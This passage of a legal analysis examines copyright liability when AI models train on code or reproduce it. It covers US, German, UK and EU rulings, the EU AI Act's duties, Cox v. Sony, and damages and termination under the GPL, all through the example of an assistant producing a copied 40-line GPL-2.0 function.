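The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped CMI from the code while preparing it for training. The appeals court treated this argument as forfeited because the programmers hadn't given enough notice that they wished to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The court didn't decide whether stripping CMI in this way would violate section 1202(b), so other rights holders can still raise the argument.

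Some claimants may have good evidence that a developer removed copyright notices. Meta reported in its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model that it kept only GitHub projects under Apache, BSD and MIT licences and removed boilerplate "such as headers". File headers often contain copyright notices, so claimants whose notices were in those headers can point to an actual removal from existing files.

Courts have ruled differently on this kind of claim. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed the news site The Intercept to sue OpenAI for allegedly using software that removed authors' names and copyright notices from articles. In California, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected authors' CMI claim against Meta. He had already held that Meta's training on their books was fair use, so removing the CMI could not have helped or hidden any infringement. If other courts follow Chhabria, a claim about removed notices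 will usually succeed only if the training was unlawful.

### Fair use and training

Training involves copying whole works, which infringes copyright unless the developer has permission or a defence such as fair use. This is a bigger problem for books than for GPL code, because the GPL already lets people copy and modify a program internally. Developers may still need a defence if the code has no licence, or if a court treats a distributed model as containing copies of its training data. The main rulings so far concern text other than code.

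| Case | Material used for training | Ruling on training | Copied output in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Fair use | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Fair use on the evidence presented | No substantial passages |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Summaries of legal points | Not fair use | No |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Song lyrics | Not yet decided | Yes |

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz* that training Claude on books was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

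The settlement makes it unlikely that a higher court will review Alsup's reasoning in this case. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports an appeal in the Ninth Circuit, but it concerns only which lawyers should share the fees. The finding on pirated books has limited relevance to code from public repositories, whose owners chose to publish it. It would matter more if a developer trained on leaked proprietary code.

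Chhabria reached a similar result in *Kadrey* two days after Alsup, but for narrower reasons. He found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive win on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had presented no evidence of such harm. Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

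The authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 to let them appeal (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026). The claims still before him are that Meta shared pirated books with others while downloading them, according to Van der Sar in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

### The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos contractors had written, each with a question and passages from opinions. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

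The trial judge compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the underlying court opinions to decide whether the contractors had copied the headnotes. For 2,243 of them (79%), he ruled that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying, because the questions closely resembled the headnotes but not the opinions. A similar comparison with possible common sources could help show whether the 40-line function was copied.

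The Third Circuit upheld the judgment on September 29, 2026. This was the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes had "a creative spark" and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to become a direct competitor. Ross compared its service with Westlaw in its advertising, and some law firms switched to Ross.

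Ross's search engine returned existing court opinions and did not write new text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* shows that Ross argued on appeal, in part, that its output did not infringe. The ruling against Ross therefore rejects the idea that training is always fair use when the output is lawful.

Commentators disagree about what the ruling means for other developers. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger rule.

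That criticism matters for code, where the merger doctrine excludes many short functions from protection. Thomson Reuters asks its editors to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible, about 20 lines of code, and generally to follow the court's wording. If text written under these constraints is original enough for copyright, the owner of a short function has a somewhat better argument for protection. But courts filter out code that efficiency or outside requirements dictate, so the comparison is limited.

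A general coding assistant is also less of a direct competitor than Ross was, because it doesn't replace most of the programs in its training data. The owner of a library with a paid commercial licence might have a stronger claim if customers stopped buying the licence because an assistant wrote the same functions.

### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office published an advance version of its report on AI training in May 2025. It concluded that only some training is fair use. Non-commercial research is likely to qualify if the model can't reproduce parts of the works. Copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content is unlikely to qualify if the developer could reasonably have bought licences.

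The US Copyright Office considers training a general-purpose model on varied data to be transformative in many cases, but it also looks at how the developer deploys the model. It weighs lost sales, lost licensing fees and competition from AI-generated works in the same market. Safeguards against copied output count in the developer's favour because they make it easier to justify training on whole works. By that standard, a filter that blocks matching code helps a developer more than an agent's log that only records the match afterwards.

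Courts don't have to follow the report. Chhabria's concern about competing works resembles the office's. But Alsup rejected a similar argument, comparing it to complaining that teaching children to write well would produce more competing books.

### When the output is a copy

The book rulings do not show that a developer may reproduce its training data. In *Bartz*, the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic had software that checked the output before users saw it. Alsup wrote that the authors would have "a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs.

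In *Kadrey*, tests designed to extract the plaintiffs' books from Llama produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks at a time. Other works and tests can give very different results. Cooper and colleagues, for example, estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. A 40-line function contains about 400 tokens, so a model that reproduces one has output well over the 50 words in *Kadrey*.

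*Concord* is a closer comparison because it concerns both training and output. In March 2026, music publishers asked the court to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in 499 songs by training Claude on their lyrics and by reproducing them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Anthropic argues that a court should judge training separately from output, that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the public web text it used, and that users cause any copying by asking for it. The day after the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited the ruling against the publishers' claim about copyright management information.

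The publishers argue that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the songs. They also argue that Anthropic undermines its own defence by saying it has no particular need for their lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). This second argument could also apply to code, since a developer that can easily do without a particular GPL project has less reason to copy it.

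Judge Eumi Lee appeared open to Anthropic's fair-use defence at a hearing in October 2026 and suggested that lyrics mixed from several songs might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Code would raise the same difficulty, because an assistant's output ranges from exact copies to edited copies to new code that uses a familiar method.

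Anthropic's argument about users is weaker for ordinary programming requests. Someone who asks for the lyrics of a named song has chosen what the model should copy. The programmer in the running example only asked for a function that did a certain job and could not have known that the result would match a GPL project. If the assistant produces the same function in repeated tests, the rights holder can reasonably attribute the copying to the model's training rather than the request. Whether a company is also liable for helping its users infringe depends on the rules for contributory liability, including the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*.

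The value of a claim over the 40 lines depends heavily on when the owner registered the copyright. An owner who registered before the infringement began can ask for damages within a range set by law, plus legal fees. An owner who registered later can generally recover only actual losses and the developer's profits from the copying, and these may be very small for a single function from a free program.

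## Claims against model developers in Europe and the United Kingdom

European courts have considered whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it, a question the main US rulings left open. If the model does contain a copy, the developer copies the GPL-2.0 function whenever it stores or shares the model, even if no user ever receives the function. Otherwise, the rights holder has to base its claim on the output or on copies the developer made during training, possibly in another country. In November 2025, an English court decided that an image model contained no copies, and a week later a German court decided that two language models did contain them.

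### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA argued that the models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT answered simple queries with large parts of them, word for word (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)).

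The Munich court largely agreed. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the output and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the model, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it didn't matter to the court that the model holds the lyrics only as probabilities. The court treated the output as a further act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

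OpenAI's main defence was the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data. But permanently memorizing lyrics goes beyond analysing them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, so the exception didn't apply to the memorized text.

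This distinction is reasonable in principle but hard for developers to follow, because they usually find out which passages a model memorized only by testing it after training.

The court held the OpenAI companies, not the users, responsible for the output. The companies had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed the architecture, according to the court's press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Thyagarajan notes in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that simple prompts don't shift liability to the user. The programmer in the running example named no project, so this reasoning would apply even more strongly to the 40-line function.

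The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It saw no need to consult the EU Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). In September 2026, Hogan Lovells listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which may decide differently.

The same chamber applied its reasoning again in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six compositions. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the chamber compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still stores a picture or song, though imperfectly. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. Because one chamber decided both cases, the second ruling adds little independent support to the first.

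The Suno court also ruled on training that took place in the United States, applying US law and rejecting fair use. But it based its jurisdiction over that training on a rule for collecting societies, according to Conventus Law. An individual programmer couldn't use that rule and would probably have to base a German claim on the model or its output.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and had dropped its claims about training and output, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which includes importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing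 copy".

Getty argued that Stability's model weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). This argument didn't depend on the weights containing any photographs. Justice Joanna Smith rejected it, holding that a model that has never stored or reproduced copyright works can't be an infringing copy, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

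The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting Smith's. The results conflict, but the facts explain much of the difference. Smith found that the model before her held no photographs, while the Munich judges had seen a model output long passages of lyrics. The owner of the GPL-2.0 function could therefore accept Smith's rule and argue that the assistant fails it because it reproduces the function.

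The two courts agreed more closely about who is responsible for a model's output. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated some images with Getty's watermark, which infringed Getty's trade marks. Smith held Stability responsible, not the person who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

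Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point. She wrote in the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that it was a question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how the developer made it, even if it contains no copyrighted works.

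That would help photographers more than the owners of GPL code. The GPL allows internal copying, so those owners would struggle to show that training in the UK would have been unlawful.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law binds German judges, is considering its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian web publisher Like Company alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reused them in answers. The publisher gives the example of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the claim rests on a special right for press publishers, not on copyright.

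Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published his opinion on November 3, 2026. He recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles and because training isn't an "online use" of them. He added that the mining exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

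According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar attaches two limits to the exception. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. One way to opt out is a robots.txt file, which lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should not access.

On output, Szpunar considered answers that Gemini builds from pages it has just retrieved. In his view, repeating facts is lawful, but an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. A coding agent that downloads a GPL file and rewrites it lightly does something similar, though the copyright holder would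 have to sue under the rules for software.

The opinion isn't binding, and the court hasn't set a date for its judgment. When the judges do rule, they may still not say whether a model contains copies. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had urged them to be cautious.

### Applying these rulings to code

Computer programs are covered by a separate EU law, the Software Directive of 2009. It gives the owner control over copying a program "by any means and in any form, in part or in whole", almost the same words that the Munich court applied to lyrics. The owner also controls any distribution to the public and any adaptation, so renaming the variables in copied code doesn't remove the need for permission.

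As in the United States, the law protects how a programmer expressed an idea, not the idea itself. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a program's functionality, programming language and data formats aren't protected as expressions of the program. The law sets no minimum length for a protected extract. In *Infopaq* (2009), the court held that 11 words from a newspaper article could be protected if they expressed the author's own creativity. The 36 matching lines could be protected if the original programmer had real choices in how to write them.

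The data mining exception covers copying and adapting programs, so a developer in the EU can probably train on public GPL code. The GPL doesn't mention data mining, and a standard GPL notice is unlikely to count as an opt-out. A project on GitHub can't use robots.txt to opt out, because GitHub controls that file. The project could put an opt-out statement in its own files, but whether that is enough depends on whether crawlers can reliably read it.

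The exception doesn't cover distributing programs to the public. If a court finds that the weights contain a GPL-licensed function, a developer who publishes them will need permission under the licence.

### The Linux kernel as a model

A small experiment shows how strange the result can be if weights never count as a copy. A programmer trained a 5-million-weight model to memorize and reproduce version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 1994. The kernel is under GPL-2.0, but the programmer published the weights under the MIT licence. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, presents the model as a protest against a draft definition of open-source AI that the model fully satisfied.

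The programmer argues in the post that the model is just a compressed form of the kernel. Dropping 5% of a program's files and compressing the rest wouldn't let anyone choose a new licence, so putting the code through a neural network shouldn't either. The programmer later posted an example of GPT-4o reproducing a kernel file, to show that the problem isn't limited to models built to reproduce code.

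The compression argument is convincing for the small model. That kernel release has about 176,000 lines, or roughly 5 MB of text, and the model's 5 million weights take up 20 MB at four bytes each. The weights have plenty of room for the entire text, and the model has no use other than reproducing it. Even Smith's ruling wouldn't protect the model, since it reproduces a copyright work every time it runs as intended.

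Most models are much smaller than their training data. OLMo 2 32B's weights take up about 64 GB at two bytes each, while the 4.6 trillion tokens in the index of its training data take up about 18 TB, nearly 300 times as much. Such a model can't contain everything it was trained on, though it can contain particular passages. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) opposes treating patterns in the weights as copies. Others who agree point out that a user may supply much of a work in the prompt, so extracting the rest doesn't prove that the model stored it.

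*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, proposes that a copy exists only if someone can perceive it through normal use. This is an attractive compromise, but the result depends on what counts as normal. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* was unlikely to appear word for word even in 100,000 attempts per passage, which few people would call normal use. If an assistant writes the GPL-2.0 function in answer to an ordinary request, a copy would clearly exist under this test.

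On the best reading of the evidence, a model contains copies of some passages but not others, and a court should decide passage by passage. The kernel model is a counterexample to the claim that weights can never be a copy, but it doesn't show whether a commercial assistant contains a copy of a given function. To show that it does, the owner needs the extraction tests with comparable unseen code.

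### Publishing weights that contain GPL code

If courts follow the Munich reasoning, GPL code will cause more trouble for developers who publish their weights than for those who keep them private, because publishing the weights also distributes every copy of the code inside them. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers distributes the output but not the weights. AGPL code may be an exception because of that licence's network clause.

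An open-weight developer couldn't solve the problem by putting the model under the GPL. The training data probably includes projects under GPL-2.0 alone and others under GPL-3.0, and no single release can comply with both licenses. It is also unclear what would count as the model's source code. GPL-2.0 defines source as the preferred form for making changes. People usually change a model by training its weights further, which suggests that the weights are their own source. But someone who wants to remove a memorized function may need the training data.

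The more likely outcome is an order to stop distributing the model, and damages. An output filter wouldn't help much, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have. A firm that only runs the weights internally is in a better position than the developer, since GPL-2.0 gives each recipient a licence directly from the original copyright owner, even if the distributor broke the terms.

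The risk currently looks smaller in England. ITLawCo's *Getty v Stability model weights not copies* concludes that the *Getty* ruling makes it safer to distribute weights and predicts that future disputes will concern output. This view is too optimistic for a model that demonstrably reproduces code, and the appeal could change the rule for other models too.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points to the summary as a way for owners to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. However, the summary gives little detail about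 code. The official template asks for large datasets and the most heavily used web domains, so an owner might learn that a developer used GitHub, but not which projects.

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily. Its copyright chapter sets out how to prevent infringing output, which the Act itself doesn't specify.

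| Subject | What signatories promise | Value to the owner of a GPL project |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Keep a policy and assign responsibility for it | Low, since they don't have to publish it |
| Lawful access | Don't bypass technical protection or crawl known piracy sites | Low, since the code is already public |
| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other common machine-readable signals | Depends on whether the project or its host has opted out |
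| Output | Use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content, and prohibit infringing uses | High, since it applies to copied functions |
| Complaints | Provide a contact and deal with substantiated complaints | Moderate, since the owner can report a function without suing |

The promise about output also applies when a developer supplies its model for another company's product. The promise doesn't require a particular filter or set a maximum rate of copying. A developer of an open-source model can meet the second half of the promise by warning users in the documentation, but it still has to take technical measures. Those measures would have to work inside the model, for example by removing duplicates from the training data, because users can switch off external filters.

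The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Developers that haven't signed must still meet the Act's requirements, but have to show in some other way that they do.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, order a developer to comply and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. At the end of 2026, the Commission can therefore act against developers of newer models who have no copyright policy or training summary. It can't fine a developer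 merely for breaking a promise in the voluntary code, though the breach could be evidence that the developer doesn't follow its own copyright policy.

The Commission also doesn't check training data work by work, and the Act doesn't entitle the owner of a GPL function to damages. An owner who wants damages or an order to stop the copying still has to sue under national copyright law.

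## Liability of tool vendors, employers and users

A rights holder doesn't have to sue the model developer, because the tool vendor, the employer and even the employer's customers may also be liable, each under different rules. The employer is the easiest target because it sells the product and can't defend itself by showing that it had never heard of the GPL-2.0 project. Under US law, anyone who copies or distributes protected code without permission infringes, whether or not they meant to, and intent mainly affects how much they pay.

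### Strict liability along the chain

When the programmer accepts the 40 lines, the editor saves a copy on the firm's computer. Because GPL-2.0 allows internal copying, the programmer has probably not infringed yet. If the original code had no licence, accepting the lines could infringe immediately.

The employer infringes when it gives a customer the product without meeting the GPL's conditions. It is liable for its own distribution and for what its employees do as part of their jobs. It is liable even if a contractor supplied the code, because the employer still distributed it. A programmer who takes part in the release can also be personally liable, but rights holders usually sue the employer because it has more money and can withdraw the product.

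A customer who only runs the product faces little risk, because GPL-2.0 doesn't restrict running a program and licenses every recipient directly. A reseller, or a manufacturer that installs the product on its devices, faces more risk because it distributes further copies and would have to supply source code that it doesn't have. Its contract with the employer may let it recover the cost.

### Who makes the copy when a model generates code

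A tool vendor can argue that its customers make the copies and it only provides the tool. US courts hold a company directly liable only if its own conduct causes the copying. They call this volitional conduct, but it doesn't require an intent to infringe.

The rule comes from cases about automated services. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal court in California held that an internet provider wasn't directly liable when its system automatically copied a user's post. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that customers who pressed "record" on a cable company's remote video recorder made the copies, even though the company owned the machines. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit asked whether the company selected the material, instigated the copying, or controlled it beyond the general operation of its service.

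These cases don't settle how this rule applies to coding assistants. A vendor can argue that its assistant is like the video recorder, since it responds automatically to a customer's request and no employee chooses the output. But a customer chooses which programme to record, whereas the programmer in the running example never chose the GPL-2.0 project. The company that trained the model chose the training data, and the model supplied the matching text.

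Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), comparing a copy shop, whose customers choose what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. A coding assistant falls between the two. For the 40-line function, the rights holder has the better argument, because nothing in the request pointed to the original. The vendor's argument would be much stronger if the programmer had named the project or pasted in the start of its function. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that simple prompts produced.

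The comparison with a video recorder is even weaker for agents. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add invoice matching to a product, and the agent creates six files, one of which contains the copied function. The programmer set the goal but chose neither the files nor their contents. If the agent also downloaded the GPL project and copied from it, the vendor's system selected a specific work during the task. The vendor can reply that the customer started the agent, gave it access to the code and could review every change. Those facts help show that the customer is liable too, but they don't rule out the vendor's liability, since more than one party can cause a copy.

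Liability also depends on where the model runs. A vendor that hosts the assistant generates the text on its own servers or gets it from the developer's servers, then sends it to the customer. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers makes the copy itself, so the developer could be directly liable only for training the model or distributing the weights.

If the vendor makes the copy, it could infringe before the employer does. The vendor would be sending the employer GPL code without the copyright notice or licence terms, which GPL-2.0 doesn't allow, while the employer would still be free to use that code internally.

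### Contributory liability after *Cox v. Sony*

A court may hold a vendor responsible for someone else's infringement even if the vendor doesn't make the copies. Many courts used to apply contributory liability to a company that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) made this kind of claim much harder to win.

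Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for failing to close the accounts of customers who repeatedly shared pirated music. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the finding of liability, although only seven joined the majority opinion. The majority held that a provider is liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

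A rights holder can prove this intent only by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts (inducement) or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no "substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses". According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court held that knowing that customers will use a service to infringe isn't enough.

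Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her opinion, so rights holders can't rely on it as the law.

GitHub welcomed the ruling, and its *Developer policy update* describes it as requiring evidence of intent to encourage or "materially contribute to" infringement. That wording is broader than the Court's test. Law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the old standard of knowledge plus material contribution.

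*Cox* was about an internet provider, so its effect on coding assistants is still debated. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, the Congressional Research Service expects that holding AI companies liable for what their users do will generally be harder. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), Arnold & Porter predicts "profound implications" for online businesses.

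A general coding assistant has substantial lawful uses, since most of what it writes doesn't copy anyone's code, so a rights holder would have to prove that the vendor induced infringement. It would be good evidence if the vendor advertised the tool as a way to recreate GPL programs without their licence obligations, or published a tutorial on removing copyright notices. A product sold only for rewriting copyleft projects so that firms can keep the rewrites closed source might count as tailored to infringement. But its maker could answer that some rewrites are lawful because they take only ideas and methods.

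### How a similarity filter affects the vendor's liability

A vendor that blocks matching code has good evidence that it doesn't want its customers to infringe, but the lack of a filter is much weaker evidence that a vendor does want this. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court considered file-sharing companies that had courted users of the music-sharing service Napster and had made no attempt to filter pirated files. The Court treated the missing filter as support for the other evidence of intent, but added in a footnote that without such evidence, a missing filter wouldn't be enough for liability if the product had substantial lawful uses.

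Letting customers switch a filter off is also defensible, because they may want to reuse permissively licensed code and credit its authors. A harder case is an agent that logs a match with a GPL project and adds the code to the product anyway. The vendor's system then has a record of the match before the employer ships the product, which could have been important evidence against the vendor under the old standard. After *Cox*, the record shows at most that the vendor knew about the match, and knowledge alone isn't enough to make the vendor liable.

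*Cox* gives vendors less reason to install filters, but they still have some, because the ruling covers only liability for someone else's infringement and doesn't protect a vendor that makes the copy itself. Rights holders now have a strong incentive to argue direct infringement, which doesn't require proof of intent.

Copyright holders can also try vicarious liability, which applies if a company has the right and ability to control the infringement and benefits from it financially, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The Supreme Court didn't consider this theory in *Cox* because, as Techdirt explains, the appeals court had already found that Cox got no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement.

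A vendor that hosts an assistant has more control over the output than an internet provider has over its customers' downloads. It can block a passage before anyone sees it, and a working filter helps prove that it can. But the vendor usually doesn't control what the employer later ships. Financial benefit is also hard to prove, because a subscriber pays the same fee whether the assistant copies code or writes something new. The rights holder would need evidence that copied code attracts customers.

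### Damages and injunctions

In the United States, the owner of an infringed work can recover its actual losses and any of the infringer's profits that came from the infringement. If the employer's product earned $500,000 in profit and a court attributed 0.5% of that to the 40 lines, the owner would receive $2,500. The owner might show a larger loss if it sells commercial licences for the same code.

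The alternative is statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss.

| Type of infringement | Statutory damages for each work |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful | Up to $150,000 |
| Innocent, with no reason to suspect infringement | As little as $200 |

These amounts apply to each work infringed, however many copies the employer sells. Copying one function from one project would lead to a single award even if the product had 10,000 customers, while copying functions from three independent projects could lead to three awards. In *Doe v. GitHub*, by contrast, damages for the claim over missing copyright notices would have multiplied with each violation.

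The owner can claim statutory damages and legal fees only if it registered the copyright before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing the work. Registering after discovering the function is generally too late, even for later sales of the same product. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering but must still meet this condition to claim statutory damages. This rule sharply limits what owners of unregistered open-source projects can demand. The Copyright Claims Board, a federal small-claims tribunal, can award up to $7,500 per work to an owner who registered late, but the employer can opt out.

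An employer that didn't know about the copying could ask for the $200 minimum. Its argument is fairly good if the assistant omitted the notice and a reasonable search found nothing, but poor if the assistant's log contained a GPL match that nobody read. An employer that keeps selling the product after receiving a credible complaint risks the higher range of damages for wilful infringement.

An injunction, a court order to stop distributing the code, may cost the employer more than damages would. To get one from a US court, the code's owner must show that it will suffer harm that money can't repair, and the court also weighs the effects on both sides and the public. A court later refused a preliminary injunction to Robert Jacobsen, the model-railway programmer who had won his appeal over the Artistic License, because he hadn't presented evidence of such harm.

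For a downloadable product, the employer could replace 36 lines and release an update within days. Replacing them in 50,000 devices already in shops would be much harder.

### Termination and cure periods

Under section 4 of GPL-2.0, anyone who distributes the program in breach of the licence automatically loses their rights under it, with no period in which to fix the breach. If the employer also uses the whole GPL-2.0 project lawfully in another product, it could lose permission to copy, modify or distribute the project, not just the 40 lines.

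Lawyers disagree about how someone gets these rights back. Some say the owner has to restore them. Others rely on section 6, under which each new copy comes with a new licence, and argue that a firm that now complies could regain its rights by downloading the program again. The employer would be safer with the owner's written agreement.

GPL-3.0 and AGPL-3.0 make it easier to regain rights after a violation. Someone who stops the violation regains them provisionally, and permanently if the copyright owner sends no notice within the next 60 days. Someone who receives a first notice from that owner regains them permanently by correcting the violation within 30 days. If the notice arrived on June 1, the employer would have until July 1 to remove the function or comply with the licence. Doing so restores permission to use the program but doesn't expressly cancel claims for earlier infringing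 copies.

Some copyright owners offer similar terms for GPL-2.0 code. Red Hat, Facebook, Google, IBM and many Linux kernel developers made such commitments in 2017. Each commitment covers only code whose copyright belongs to the company or person making it, so the employer should check whether the project's owner has made one.

### The award in *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange*

A French case shows how large damages can be when a GPL library is an important part of a commercial product. Entr'Ouvert, a cooperative owned by its 19 employees, wrote Lasso, a library that lets people log in once to use several websites. It offered Lasso under GPL-2.0 or a paid commercial licence. The telecoms company Orange built Lasso into an identity system it sold to the French state, which used the system in a public-services website from 2009 to 2016.

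Entr'Ouvert sued Orange in 2011 over its use of Lasso. A trial court held in 2019 that Entr'Ouvert couldn't sue for copyright infringement, apparently leaving it only a contract claim, but France's highest civil court disagreed in 2022. In *Entre’Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024), the Cour d'appel de Paris found that Orange had violated four sections of the licence by modifying Lasso without licensing the whole system free of charge, withholding the source code, distributing Lasso outside the licence's terms, and combining it with proprietary software without asking permission.

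Orange argued that it hadn't distributed Lasso because the public only used a website, but the court found that selling and delivering the system to the state was distribution. A firm that builds a website for a client should therefore expect the same duties as one that sells a program, even if visitors never receive the server's code.

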